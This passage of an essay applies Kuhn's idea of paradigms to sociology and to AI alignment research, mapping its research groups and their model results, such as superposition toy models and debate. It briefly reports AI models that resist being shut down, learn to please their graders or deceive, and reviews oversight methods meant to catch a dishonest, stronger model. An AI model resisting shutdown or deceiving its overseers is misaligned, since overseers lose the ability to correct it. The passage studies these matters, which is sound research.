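Eckberg and Hill take their positive example from research on how people change their attitudes. The theory of *cognitive dissonance* holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict, and may change their beliefs to reduce it. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do very dull tasks for an hour. They paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell another person that the tasks were enjoyable. Later, on a scale from −5 to +5, the students paid $1 rated the tasks at 1.35 on average, compared with −0.05 for those paid $20 and −0.45 for those who had not been asked to lie. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $1 was too little to justify the lie, so the students paid that amount came to believe it.

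Elliot Aronson and Carlsmith adapted this solution to a new problem in 1963. They forbade children to play with an attractive toy, threatening some mildly and others severely. Children who obeyed a mild threat tended to like the toy less afterwards, but those who obeyed a severe threat did not. The mild threat corresponds to the small payment, because neither seems enough to justify what the person did. Psychologists went on to make and solve many puzzles of this kind.

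In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported an experiment that raised doubts about part of the tradition. It involved nearly 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories, many of whom wrote an essay against their own opinion. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts that people will change their minds more if they feel they wrote the essay freely. The experiment found no significant difference in how much participants with much choice and those with little changed their minds, though its essay topic and setting differed from those of the 1959 experiment.

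If that result holds generally, dissonance researchers had a community, exemplars and a visible tradition, but lacked consistent success on one of their central problems. Eckberg and Hill's requirements would not have revealed that lack of success. These requirements show whether a group has an exemplar, but we still need Kuhn's conditions to judge how good the exemplar is.

### The case for permanent plurality

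Some writers argue that we should not expect the social sciences to settle on one paradigm. Martínez González, in *El estatuto epistémico de las ciencias humanas*, argues that having many theories is part of what makes these fields the kind of science they are, because they have to interpret social life as well as test claims about it, and because the social and historical world is complex and plural. *Defining disciplinary research in the social sciences* likewise recommends using different theories and methods for different aspects of society. It accepts that sociology has research communities but denies that paradigms drive them.

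The essay also checks whether several well-known approaches have such communities. Pierre Bourdieu was the most cited author in a count of 42 sociology journals, with 9,853 citations compared with Weber's 6,135, but the essay finds no obvious cumulative body of research that follows from Bourdieu's ideas. Networks that still do ethnomethodology as its founders described it are also hard to find, according to the essay, although in 1978 Ritzer expected it to be the big growth field among the theories of social definition. The essay's best candidate for an approach with such a community is analytical sociology, which explains social outcomes through the actions and interactions of individuals, often with computer simulations.

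Noguera thinks the belief that sociology will always have several paradigms protects sociologists from criticism, because each group can say that outsiders are judging it by the wrong paradigm. In his view, sociology is still pre-paradigmatic, because it has the journals, degrees and conferences of normal science but doesn't work the way normal science does. He is right that followers of a tradition can spend their time interpreting its classics instead of testing it. But his diagnosis relies on Kuhn's 1962 view that a science without a dominant paradigm is pre-paradigmatic, which fits badly with Kuhn's later view that schools have paradigms too.

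Long disagreement is weak evidence that a field will always have rival schools, since the study of light had them for many centuries before reaching a consensus. The complexity of society is a better argument, but it may instead show that sociology has several specialties, a view that needs no special philosophy of social science to defend it. If one approach explains why crime rates differ between cities and another explains how police officers decide whom to stop, both can be right.

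Groups are permanent rivals only if they give incompatible answers to the same questions and there is no prospect of deciding between them. Sociologists disagreed about whether their approaches were rivals in this sense. In his 1975 presidential address to the American Sociological Association, Lewis Coser attacked ethnomethodology as trivial and "an orgy of subjectivism". That same year, Robert Merton wrote that many ideas in structural analysis and symbolic interactionism were opposed to one another only as ham is opposed to eggs. Both could have been right, because they were discussing different pairs of approaches.

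### Questions in order

An observer can judge whether a field has no paradigm, several, or one by answering the following questions in order. The order prevents the observer from defining communities by their paradigms, or from calling rivals separate specialties once they succeed.

1. **Which communities work on the topic?** Training, meetings, exchanged drafts and correspondence are the best evidence. If no community specialises in the topic, it is not yet a field, and the lack of a shared paradigm means little.
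2. **Are any of them rivals?** Groups that work on different problems are separate specialties, and each needs its own verdict. Groups that claim the same problems and reject each other's solutions are schools.
3. **Does each community have a solved problem that its members adapt to new ones?** If none does, the field has no paradigm in the narrow sense, however firmly each group holds its general outlook.
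4. **Does adapting it work?** Members should be able to say in advance which new problems they can solve, usually solve them, and learn from their failures how to do better. If they can't, their exemplar is weak, and a large literature built on it may be premature normal science.
5. **If rival schools have working exemplars, did the field agree before?** If so, it is in a crisis between two paradigms. If not, it has several paradigms and has yet to reach a consensus.

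A field has one mature paradigm if its members share exemplars that pass the fourth test and no rival school claims the same problems.

Before Newton, the study of light had rival schools but apparently no model solutions about what light was, so it fails at the third question. Electricity in about 1740 had rival schools and at least one model solution that worked for a narrow range of problems. By 1818, after a period of agreement, the study of light had two competing paradigms. Sociology's broad perspectives fail at the third question, but status attainment research should be judged separately.

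The answer will be mixed for many fields, because one school may have a reliable exemplar while its rivals have weak ones or none. The answer can also change. Masterman conceded that nobody can tell a new research line from the beginning of a new science until several lines have converged. An observer in 1740 could have seen that Gray's method of conducting electricity worked, but not that it would soon belong to a single science of electricity.

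## Which groups make up alignment research

Like "heat", the names "AI safety" and "AI alignment" are poor guides to who forms a community. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no agreement on what makes a project part of AI safety. Researchers often endorse a broad definition that covers every attempt to reduce harm from AI, but treat work on biased algorithms or misinformation as marginal. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three aims called "alignment": getting a system to do its tasks reliably, keeping deployed systems from making social problems worse, and stopping future systems from taking control. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in work on the danger of a takeover, and researchers with the other aims adopted it later.

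The field is big enough to contain several communities of the size Kuhn described, about a hundred specialists each. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety that year, twice as many as in 2022. But Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual list of research agendas, puts more than 500 people "in some sense" on a single activity, adjusting language models by optimising their output, so the two estimates must define the field differently.

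### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

The largest study of who works with whom examines the wider division between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conference venues, published between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

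They labeled each author based on the author's papers, then linked coauthors in a network of the 4,564 people with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of the links joined people on the same side. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure can be higher than both because a link between the sides lowers both sides' figures but counts only once in the total. The percentages fit a network in which, of every 100 links, 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers, and 17 join one of each. Then 83 of the 100 links join people on the same side, but only 47 of the 64 links involving a safety researcher do (73%), and 36 of the 53 involving an ethics researcher (68%).

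This calculation divides authors into two groups, safety and ethics, yet 2,328 of the 4,564, just over half, had written on both subjects. The calculation must include some of these people, because every link between the groups involves at least one of them. Someone who has written only on safety can't have a joint paper with someone who has written only on ethics, since that paper would give at least one of them a publication on the other subject. The calculation apparently assigned people who had written on both to one group or the other.

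This is circular in the same way as Kuhn's first definition, though less so. The labels and the links come from the same papers, so co-authors will tend to have matching labels even if nobody prefers to work with their own kind. Suppose that everybody writes three papers, picks co-authors at random, tosses a coin to decide whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and is labelled by the topic of most of their papers. If two people have written one paper together, on safety, each has a 3/4 chance of being labelled a safety researcher. Their labels therefore match with probability 9/16 + 1/16, or 62.5%, compared with 50% for two people who share no paper.

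Roytburg and Miller compared their network with random ones, made by shuffling the labels and by rewiring the links. Both procedures cut the connection between a label and the papers it came from, so neither shows how much of the 83.1% results from the method itself. The figure is well above 62.5%, and I would be surprised if the division weren't real, but the size of the division is uncertain.

Their other measures are weaker evidence of a gap between safety and ethics. Chains of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. But such chains connected 23.6% of pairs within safety and only 15.0% within ethics. Ethics researchers were thus slightly more likely to be connected this way to safety researchers than to each other, perhaps because "AI ethics" covers several communities.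 Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the two fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. With shuffled labels the figure is still 52.9%, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the division between safety and ethics.

The study leaves out journals, company reports, preprints and forum posts, where a lot of alignment research appears. Roytburg and Miller also say that co-authorship measures who works together, not who reads whom. Two of their choices create a larger problem for finding the groups within alignment. They fixed two labels in advance, and their safety keywords include topics, such as jailbreaking, that many people study without any interest in alignment.

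A newer study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), also divides the research into AI ethics and AI safety. It compares 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took the safety papers from an earlier collection and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model rated how far each paper engaged with the other field and classified 95.4% of all the papers as "disengagement". Of the remaining 163, 72 acknowledged the other field but went their own way, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 attacked the other field.

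Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper could be rated disengaged just by never mentioning the other field. Most papers in any specialty never mention most other specialties. The 32 attacks are better evidence of rivalry, but they make up less than 1% of the papers.

Jha and colleagues give an example of a possible conflict between the two sides. Researchers who worry about misinformation may want language models to make fewer things up, while researchers who fear a takeover may object because the same change makes the models more capable. Both sides can agree that the method works and still disagree about whether anyone should use it. This is a conflict of aims, whereas Kuhn's rival schools disagree about what counts as a solution. Safety and ethics researchers compete for money and attention much as the vaccine developers and the mosquito breeders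 would, so on this evidence they are mostly separate specialties.

### Clusters of texts and camps of opinion

In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Jan Kirchner and colleagues looked for divisions within the field. They collected papers and forum posts and used an algorithm to group them by textual similarity. This gave five clusters, which they named agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. They also listed the leading authors in each cluster and compared what people posted on forums with what they released as papers.

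Kirchner and colleagues warned that similar texts needn't share a method or an agenda. An algorithm that compares only words may group opponents together, as can one that counts citations, since some citations are hostile. The map is also out of date. It dates from June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, when several of today's most active lines of work hardly existed.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their beliefs for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The answers fell into two camps, which *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes as people who see AI as a controllable tool and give a low probability, and people who see it as an uncontrollable agent and give a high one. The experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried.

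These are distinct camps, but the survey gives no evidence that they are communities. Two people can give the same answers without having met, read the same papers or trained under the same teachers. Sorting people by their beliefs also reverses Kuhn's order, which is to find the communities first. And most of the division seems to be between people who know the safety literature and people who don't, so it is little evidence of how alignment researchers divide among themselves.

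### Two communities that studied the same thing

The best evidence about groups of researchers concerns *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside a model. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) tried to explain why researchers disagreed about what makes interpretability "mechanistic". They found two technical meanings. The narrow one requires identifying the causes inside a network that produce its output, while the broad one covers any study of a model's internals. They also found two cultural meanings, in which the word refers either to work by members of a particular community or to the whole field.

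The older of the two communities they describe began among researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. It gained a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018 and its own track at that field's main conference in 2020. The newer community began with work on image recognition. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from a popular method that highlighted the pixels a model relied on. In 2021 Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, which the older community had been studying for years.

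Many people who joined the newer community came from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that understanding AI systems could reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Many researchers in the older community didn't know about this work. When the newer community began to publish at conferences, researchers in the older one complained that the newcomers were reinventing known methods and ignoring about five years of literature.

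Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to the two communities by how the lead authors entered the field and whom they are tied to. This is close to Kuhn's community-first rule. Someone who sorted the papers by method instead would have found one community, because both groups were probing the same kinds of model with similar tools. One popular guide even classified a technique called activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper it credited for the technique.

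Kuhn's two categories, rival schools and separate specialties, leave out communities that do much the same work, from compatible viewpoints, without reading each other. These two groups were such communities. They claimed the same problems and competed for students and grants, but "you have reinvented our method" is an odd complaint to make against a rival, since anyone who makes it concedes that the method is good. They weren't separate specialties either, because neither had a subject of its own.

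Saphra and Wiegreffe write that by 2024 many in the older community had adopted the word "mechanistic", and speakers from both sides appeared at the same meetings. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), however, holds that academics have not broadly taken up the term. In both accounts, the two groups have similar goals, so it makes sense to treat the division as closing.

### Training, venues and judges

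Kuhn also expected the members of a community to have similar training. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that since 2021 a mentoring programme called MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) has been a main route into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. It places newcomers with an established researcher for a few months. Its mentors have included John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, and Evan Hubinger, who studies models trained to misbehave. Two people can therefore go through the same programme and learn quite different research. A list of its graduates would show who belongs to the wider field but not to which group, so a list of who worked under whom would be more useful.

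In 2021, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi wrote that readers could best place a new post on the Alignment Forum by its author and a few keywords. These usually pointed to one of several "schools", each tied to a particular researcher or laboratory. In complexity theory, a branch of computer science, Shimi thought readers hardly needed to know who had written a paper, because their training had taught them what kinds of result to expect. Shimi's account is a good sign that alignment had recognisable groups at the time, but it doesn't show that they were schools in Kuhn's sense. Readers could also place medical papers by author and keywords if one laboratory studied kidneys and another studied lungs.

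Laboratories are a poor guide to the groups today, because researchers from different laboratories work together. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical account of why some traits spread while a model learns from rewards. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller organisations, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. That July, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo and OpenAI, had published experiments on models that learn to please whoever grades them. Arb Research also lists a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for misalignment. By taking part, each company accepted its competitor's staff as competent judges.

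But the people who worked together on these papers already do similar work. The papers would be evidence against treating OpenAI and Anthropic as separate schools, but they don't show whether any group that runs experiments on models has much to do with, say, the people who prove theorems about agents. An observer would need to look inside the organisations to find out. Arb Research lists separate teams at Anthropic for scalable alignment, interpretability and "alignment stress-testing", led by Jan Leike, Olah and Hubinger respectively. Google DeepMind also has separate teams for interpretability and for overseeing capable models. These divisions are not strict. Nanda's interpretability group at DeepMind, for example, has also investigated why models sometimes resist being shut down.

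It is harder to say who judges whose work. Few alignment researchers have the exclusive audience of peers that Kuhn described. At the big machine-learning conferences, their reviewers may come from any part of machine learning. Jha and colleagues want conferences to set up separate pools of reviewers for the different aims called alignment, so the groups presumably don't control their own reviewing yet. On the forums, anybody with an account can criticise a post, but most of those who do already follow that kind of research.

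Separate standards would be another sign of separate communities. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) suggests that only a few sub-communities evaluate their methods against the worst case. It reports no such evaluations in the papers it reviewed on human feedback or mechanistic interpretability. However, one person classified all ten papers in its pilot, and the sub-areas were chosen by topic beforehand.

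### A working list of four

This evidence supports a provisional list of four groups:

| Group | What its members do | Where they mostly work | Where they mostly publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | develop mathematical and philosophical theories of goal-directed systems | small institutes, or independently | forums, some papers |
| Mechanistic interpretability | work out how models compute their answers | AI companies, universities | company websites, forums, conferences |
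| Human feedback and scalable oversight | train models on people's judgments, and look for ways to judge work that people can't easily check | AI companies, universities | machine-learning conferences, company reports |
| Deliberately misaligned research models | train models to misbehave in order to study them | AI companies, small institutes | preprints, company websites, forums |

Agent foundations has the most distinct origins. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the early work to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. They and their readers discussed AI in terms of decision theory, largely in online communities and new research centres. Experiments became common only after about 2014, when machine learning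 had begun to advance quickly and the field attracted more people and money. The other three groups grew out of that later period.

Mechanistic interpretability has the best evidence of being a distinct group, which comes from Saphra and Wiegreffe. Human feedback and scalable oversight could be counted as one group because Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped write founding papers in both, on learning from human preferences in 2017 and on having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge in 2018. But they could arguably be two groups, since many of the hundreds of people who now train commercial models on feedback may have no interest in oversight. Those people may be closer to a profession than to one of Kuhn's small communities.

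The researchers who study deliberately misaligned models are the least clearly a separate group. They have a team at Anthropic and collaborators elsewhere, but many of them also belong to one of the other groups. A proper map of who supervises whom and who exchanges drafts might show that studying these models is a method several groups use.

Most pairs on the list look like specialties. Interpretability researchers need models with known faults to test their tools on, and the people who train misaligned models can supply them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested ways of detecting lies on a collection of dishonest models. Using another group's models as test cases is a strong form of acceptance. Interpretability and oversight researchers both want to know whether a model's answer can be trusted, but one group looks inside the model while the other has people or other models examine the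 answer. If one approach worked, the other might lose funding, but that wouldn't show it was wrong.

Relations are more strained between researchers who study misaligned models and those who work on human feedback. If a model keeps its bad behaviour through standard training, that is a problem for the researchers who rely on that training. As with Kuhn's example of new instruments, this doesn't make the two groups rivals, because the feedback researchers can accept the result and try to improve their training.

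Agent foundations and human feedback are the best candidates for rival schools. Some agent-foundations researchers believe that training on feedback can't get a system much more capable than people to pursue the right goals, even if it works well on present models, and that a theory of agents has to come first. Many who work on feedback expect to fix problems as they appear. The two views can't both be right about what alignment requires, and each group would regard the other's success as evidence against its own view.

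The rivalry may be one-sided, though. Only 21% of the experts in Field's survey had heard of instrumental convergence, a central idea of the older theoretical tradition. It holds that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as money or computing power. Field's sample extended well beyond alignment researchers, but the result suggests that many people who train models on feedback may not know they have a rival.

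Nobody can yet tell whether each side would accept the other's solution, because the systems they disagree about don't exist. Agent-foundations researchers can agree that feedback makes today's models more useful and still deny that it solves their problem. But an observer could ask both them and the feedback researchers now which future result would change their minds. If the two sides named the same experiment and predicted different outcomes, they would be rival schools. If agent-foundations researchers said that no behaviour of a trained model could count either way, they would be more accurately described as working on a different problem.

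## What each alignment group treats as a model solution

Researchers may cite a result for years without adapting it to a new problem, so a group's most famous result may not be its exemplar. Newcomers learn an exemplar as a pattern, and it gives members puzzles whose solutions they can recognise and agree on. It also matters whether other groups accept these solutions. Each of the four groups on the working list has at least one result that might be an exemplar.

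### Agent foundations: prices for unproved statements

One of the best-known results in agent foundations concerns *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about the result of a calculation that nobody has done yet. Probability theory handles this badly. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. Under the laws of probability, a consequence must be at least as probable as the statement it follows from. So if φ is true, a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2 before calculating anything.

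*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover works out which statements are true. A trader is any strategy that a computer can work out fairly quickly, and it exploits the market if it makes unlimited profits at limited risk. A *logical inductor* is any sequence of prices that no trader can exploit.

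This one requirement has many consequences. If a share in φ costs 30 cents and a share in its negation costs 50, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be certain of a dollar, so the prices can't stay inconsistent in this way. The price of φ also has to settle down, because if it kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, never holding more than one share.

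Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can produce such prices. One part of the program, the trading firm, combines all possible traders. It gives trader number *k*, with a budget of *b* dollars, a weight of 2^(−*k*−*b*). The other part, the market maker, sets each day's prices so that the firm gains almost nothing. If some trader could still make unlimited profits, the firm would receive a fixed fraction of them, which is also unlimited. The other traders could not cancel this out, because their combined losses can't exceed Σ *b* · 2^(−*k*−*b*) = 2 dollars. The firm's profits would then be unlimited, which the market maker prevents, so no such trader exists.

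The program learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7, if there is no quick way to predict the digit. But Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". The program is extremely slow, and no computable formula can give the time it will take to assign a high probability to a provable statement. They also list problems they had not solved, including how to focus the program on a single question and how to reason sensibly about impossible cases, as mathematicians did before 1994 when they discussed what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false.

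*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty and builds on its market. The result is therefore famous, and perhaps an exemplar for a few specialists. But *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, gives it one paragraph. The theorem Levine works through and sets a problem on is about programs that cooperate.

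### Agent foundations: programs that prove they will cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then it would defect against a copy that differed only in layout. A better design, FairBot, cooperates if it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it.

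Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from a theorem the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, which states that if a formal system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it can also prove φ. Let φ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The system can prove that if φ is provable, each FairBot will find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes φ true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove φ, so both FairBots cooperate. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the system proves only true statements about the programs.

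Other researchers have extended this solution much as Huygens extended Galileo's. FairBot may search forever, so Andrew Critch limited it to proofs of at most *k* symbols and showed that two copies still cooperate once *k* is large enough. His argument assumed certain properties of the proof system, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) removes these assumptions for one system. Levine says that Duclaux and colleagues have also had a computer check proofs of cooperation, which an automated method writes for pairs of programs. Levine sets newcomers the problem of finding how large *k* has to be, perhaps starting with a table of the smallest *k* that works for some simple programs.

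Researchers can recognise a solution to such a puzzle because it is a proof. Some of them would rather have a program simulate its opponent than look for proofs about it, but they don't dispute the FairBot theorem. So the theorem is a good exemplar, though for a narrow range of problems. Language models don't decide whether to cooperate by searching for proofs in arithmetic, and nobody can yet read a model's goals from its code. Other groups can accept the theorem because it has little effect on their own work.

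*Pre-paradigmatic*, a short explanation of the term on a page about the agent-foundations group Dovetail, says that the field agrees on a cluster of problems but not on concepts or methods. FairBot is a small exception to this lack of agreed concepts and methods. The larger problem of what makes something an agent with goals still has no model solution.

### Interpretability: five features in two dimensions

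Many neurons in a network respond to several unrelated things, which makes mechanistic interpretability much harder. A possible explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied this in networks small enough to understand completely.

Their simplest network has to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. It computes *h* = *Wx* from the features *x*, and then the output ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features are usually present, the network represents the two most important ones as arrows at right angles and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents four features as two pairs of opposite arrows. When each is absent 90% of the time,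 it represents all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

A simplified calculation shows why it matters how rare the features are. Suppose each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and the five arrows have equal length and point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are 72° apart, and the others are 144° apart. If the squared length of each arrow is 1.45 and *b* is −0.45, then a single feature produces these outputs:

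- for the feature itself, 1.45 − 0.45 = 1;
- for its two neighbours, 1.45 cos 72° − 0.45 ≈ 0;
- for the other two, 1.45 cos 144° − 0.45 ≈ −1.62, which ReLU replaces with 0.

The network perfectly recovers a feature that occurs alone. But if two features that aren't neighbours occur together, it outputs 0 for both and 0.45 for the absent feature between them. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, two or more occur together in only about 8% of cases, so the network gains by storing all five in a pentagon. That figure rises to 81% if each is absent half the time, and the pentagon would then be useless.

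The toy model is the clearest exemplar in alignment research. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, presents it as a textbook would, and Elhage and colleagues published a notebook that readers can use to reproduce the pentagon. ARENA, a training programme for people entering technical safety research, has them rebuild the model as an exercise, much like those at the end of a physics chapter.

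Researchers have also adapted the toy model to new problems. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) calls it "the standard theoretical model of superposition" and uses a version with 100 features and 20 hidden units to find out why tiny changes to an input can fool a network. In this version, changing the amount of superposition changes how easily the network is fooled, and vice versa. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the toy model to check a new way of measuring superposition, which is possible because researchers who build a toy network know its features.

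In a real network nobody knows what the features are, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear which of their results would carry over.

### Interpretability: sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders were the main attempt to carry the results over. If a network's activity **x** is a sum of a few overlapping features, a second network might be able to separate them. A sparse autoencoder approximates **x** as Σ *z*ⱼ**d**ⱼ, where the **d**ⱼ are directions it has learned and most of the *z*ⱼ are zero. In a standard version, training minimises

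‖**x** − Σ *z*ⱼ**d**ⱼ‖² + *λ* Σ |*z*ⱼ|.

The first term penalises inaccuracy, and the second penalises using many directions at once. Researchers used early autoencoders to find directions that seemed to stand for DNA sequences or legal language. They then applied the method to much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on artificial data containing 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be true of real networks, four leading designs all accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. But three found only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth found 43%.

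The way they generated the data helps explain how both results can be true. They drew the features' frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^−5.5 and 10^−1.2. The most common 9% of features therefore produce about 59% of all the activity, so an autoencoder can reconstruct most of the data while missing nearly all the rare features. This would be a serious fault in a safety tool, since plans to deceive people may also be rare.

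Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a real language model while holding some of their parts at or near random values. These scored nearly as well as normal ones:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Having directions that are easy to interpret | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making precise edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

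The result shows that high scores on these tests are poor evidence that the trained directions are meaningful. It doesn't show that the directions are meaningless, because in one of these versions each direction could turn by up to 37° from its random starting point, which left room for some learning.

Other results support this. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that an autoencoder trained twice, with only the random starting values changed, shares about 30% of its features between the two runs. It also cites several studies in which simpler methods did better than sparse autoencoders, including one by Google DeepMind on a safety-related task.

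By Kuhn's standards, this result is partly encouraging. Interpretability researchers had a puzzle, knew what a solution would look like, and could tell that they hadn't found one. Astrologers couldn't do the same with a failed forecast. But the fault could lie in the autoencoders, the tests, or the assumption that real networks consist of sparse features. The toy model gives researchers no good way to tell which, so its usefulness for real networks is still in doubt.

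### Human feedback: learning from comparisons

The group that works on human feedback and scalable oversight has two candidates. One is the method that Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017 for teaching a system a task that is hard to define but easy to judge. People compared pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. The researchers then fitted a reward *r* to these choices by assuming that people prefer clip A to clip B with probability

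1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, for example, people should choose A about 73% of the time. The robot then practised to increase its predicted reward, and learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

Developers of language models have used the same pattern for years, with written answers in place of video clips. Newcomers learn it, researchers keep adapting it, and other groups accept that it makes models more useful. It is the most widely accepted solution in the field. But it works only if people can tell which answer is better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that human judgments are expensive and that the AI judgments developers use instead can be easy to exploit. Scalable oversight researchers work on the cases where this solution is no longer reliable.

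### Scalable oversight: debate

Debate is the best candidate for an exemplar of oversight itself. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that a lie will be easier to expose than to defend.

Suppose two systems disagree about the total of 1,024 numbers, more than the judge has time to add. The dishonest system states a false total and must then give a subtotal for each half of the list. The judge checks that the subtotals add up to the stated total. If they do, at least one of them must be false. The honest system points to a false one, and they repeat the process with that half. After ten rounds and ten small additions by the judge, a single number is left, and the judge looks it up.

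Irving, Christiano and Amodei also ran an experiment in which the judge was a program that tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when two AI debaters, each arguing for a different digit, took turns choosing the pixels.

Later experiments follow this pattern but use harder questions and human or language-model judges. A typical one compares debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for an answer that may be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in several such experiments were more accurate with debate. In one, by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and of language-model judges from 48% to 76%.

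More recent results are less consistent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. On related topics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The study interprets this second rise as a benefit that carries over, but with a *p*-value of 1.0, the data give no evidence of one. Weaker language models sometimes improved and sometimes got worse.

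*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate between two AI systems with a method in which they work through their disagreement together. The new method did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with stronger judges. These figures come from a single pair of AI systems, but they are relevant to the most important case for oversight, where the judge is much weaker than the systems.

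These experiments answer their own questions clearly, but researchers still disagree about when debate works. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* is more favourable to debate than the study of weaker AI models, but it uses debate to produce training rewards rather than to correct a judge's beliefs, so both could be right. Nobody yet has a rule for predicting which kinds of judge, question and debate will work well together.

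The theory does help explain why debate might fail. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* has a person check a single model's answer, and its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. Small errors like these build up. If a judge got one round in twenty wrong, and any mistake spoiled the outcome, a ten-round debate would end correctly only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time. Most important questions also don't divide into halves as neatly as a list of numbers does.

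Joshua Engels and colleagues tried in 2025 to measure how fast oversight gets worse as the gap in ability grows, using Elo ratings, the chess measure of playing strength. At a gap of 400 points, which would make the stronger player about a 10-to-1 favourite, oversight succeeded 52% of the time in debate and 9–14% in three other games. The rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger still. This is the sort of quantitative prediction that Kuhn expected of a mature field, but the rates come from games that the researchers designed themselves.

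### Misaligned research models: from bad code to bad behaviour

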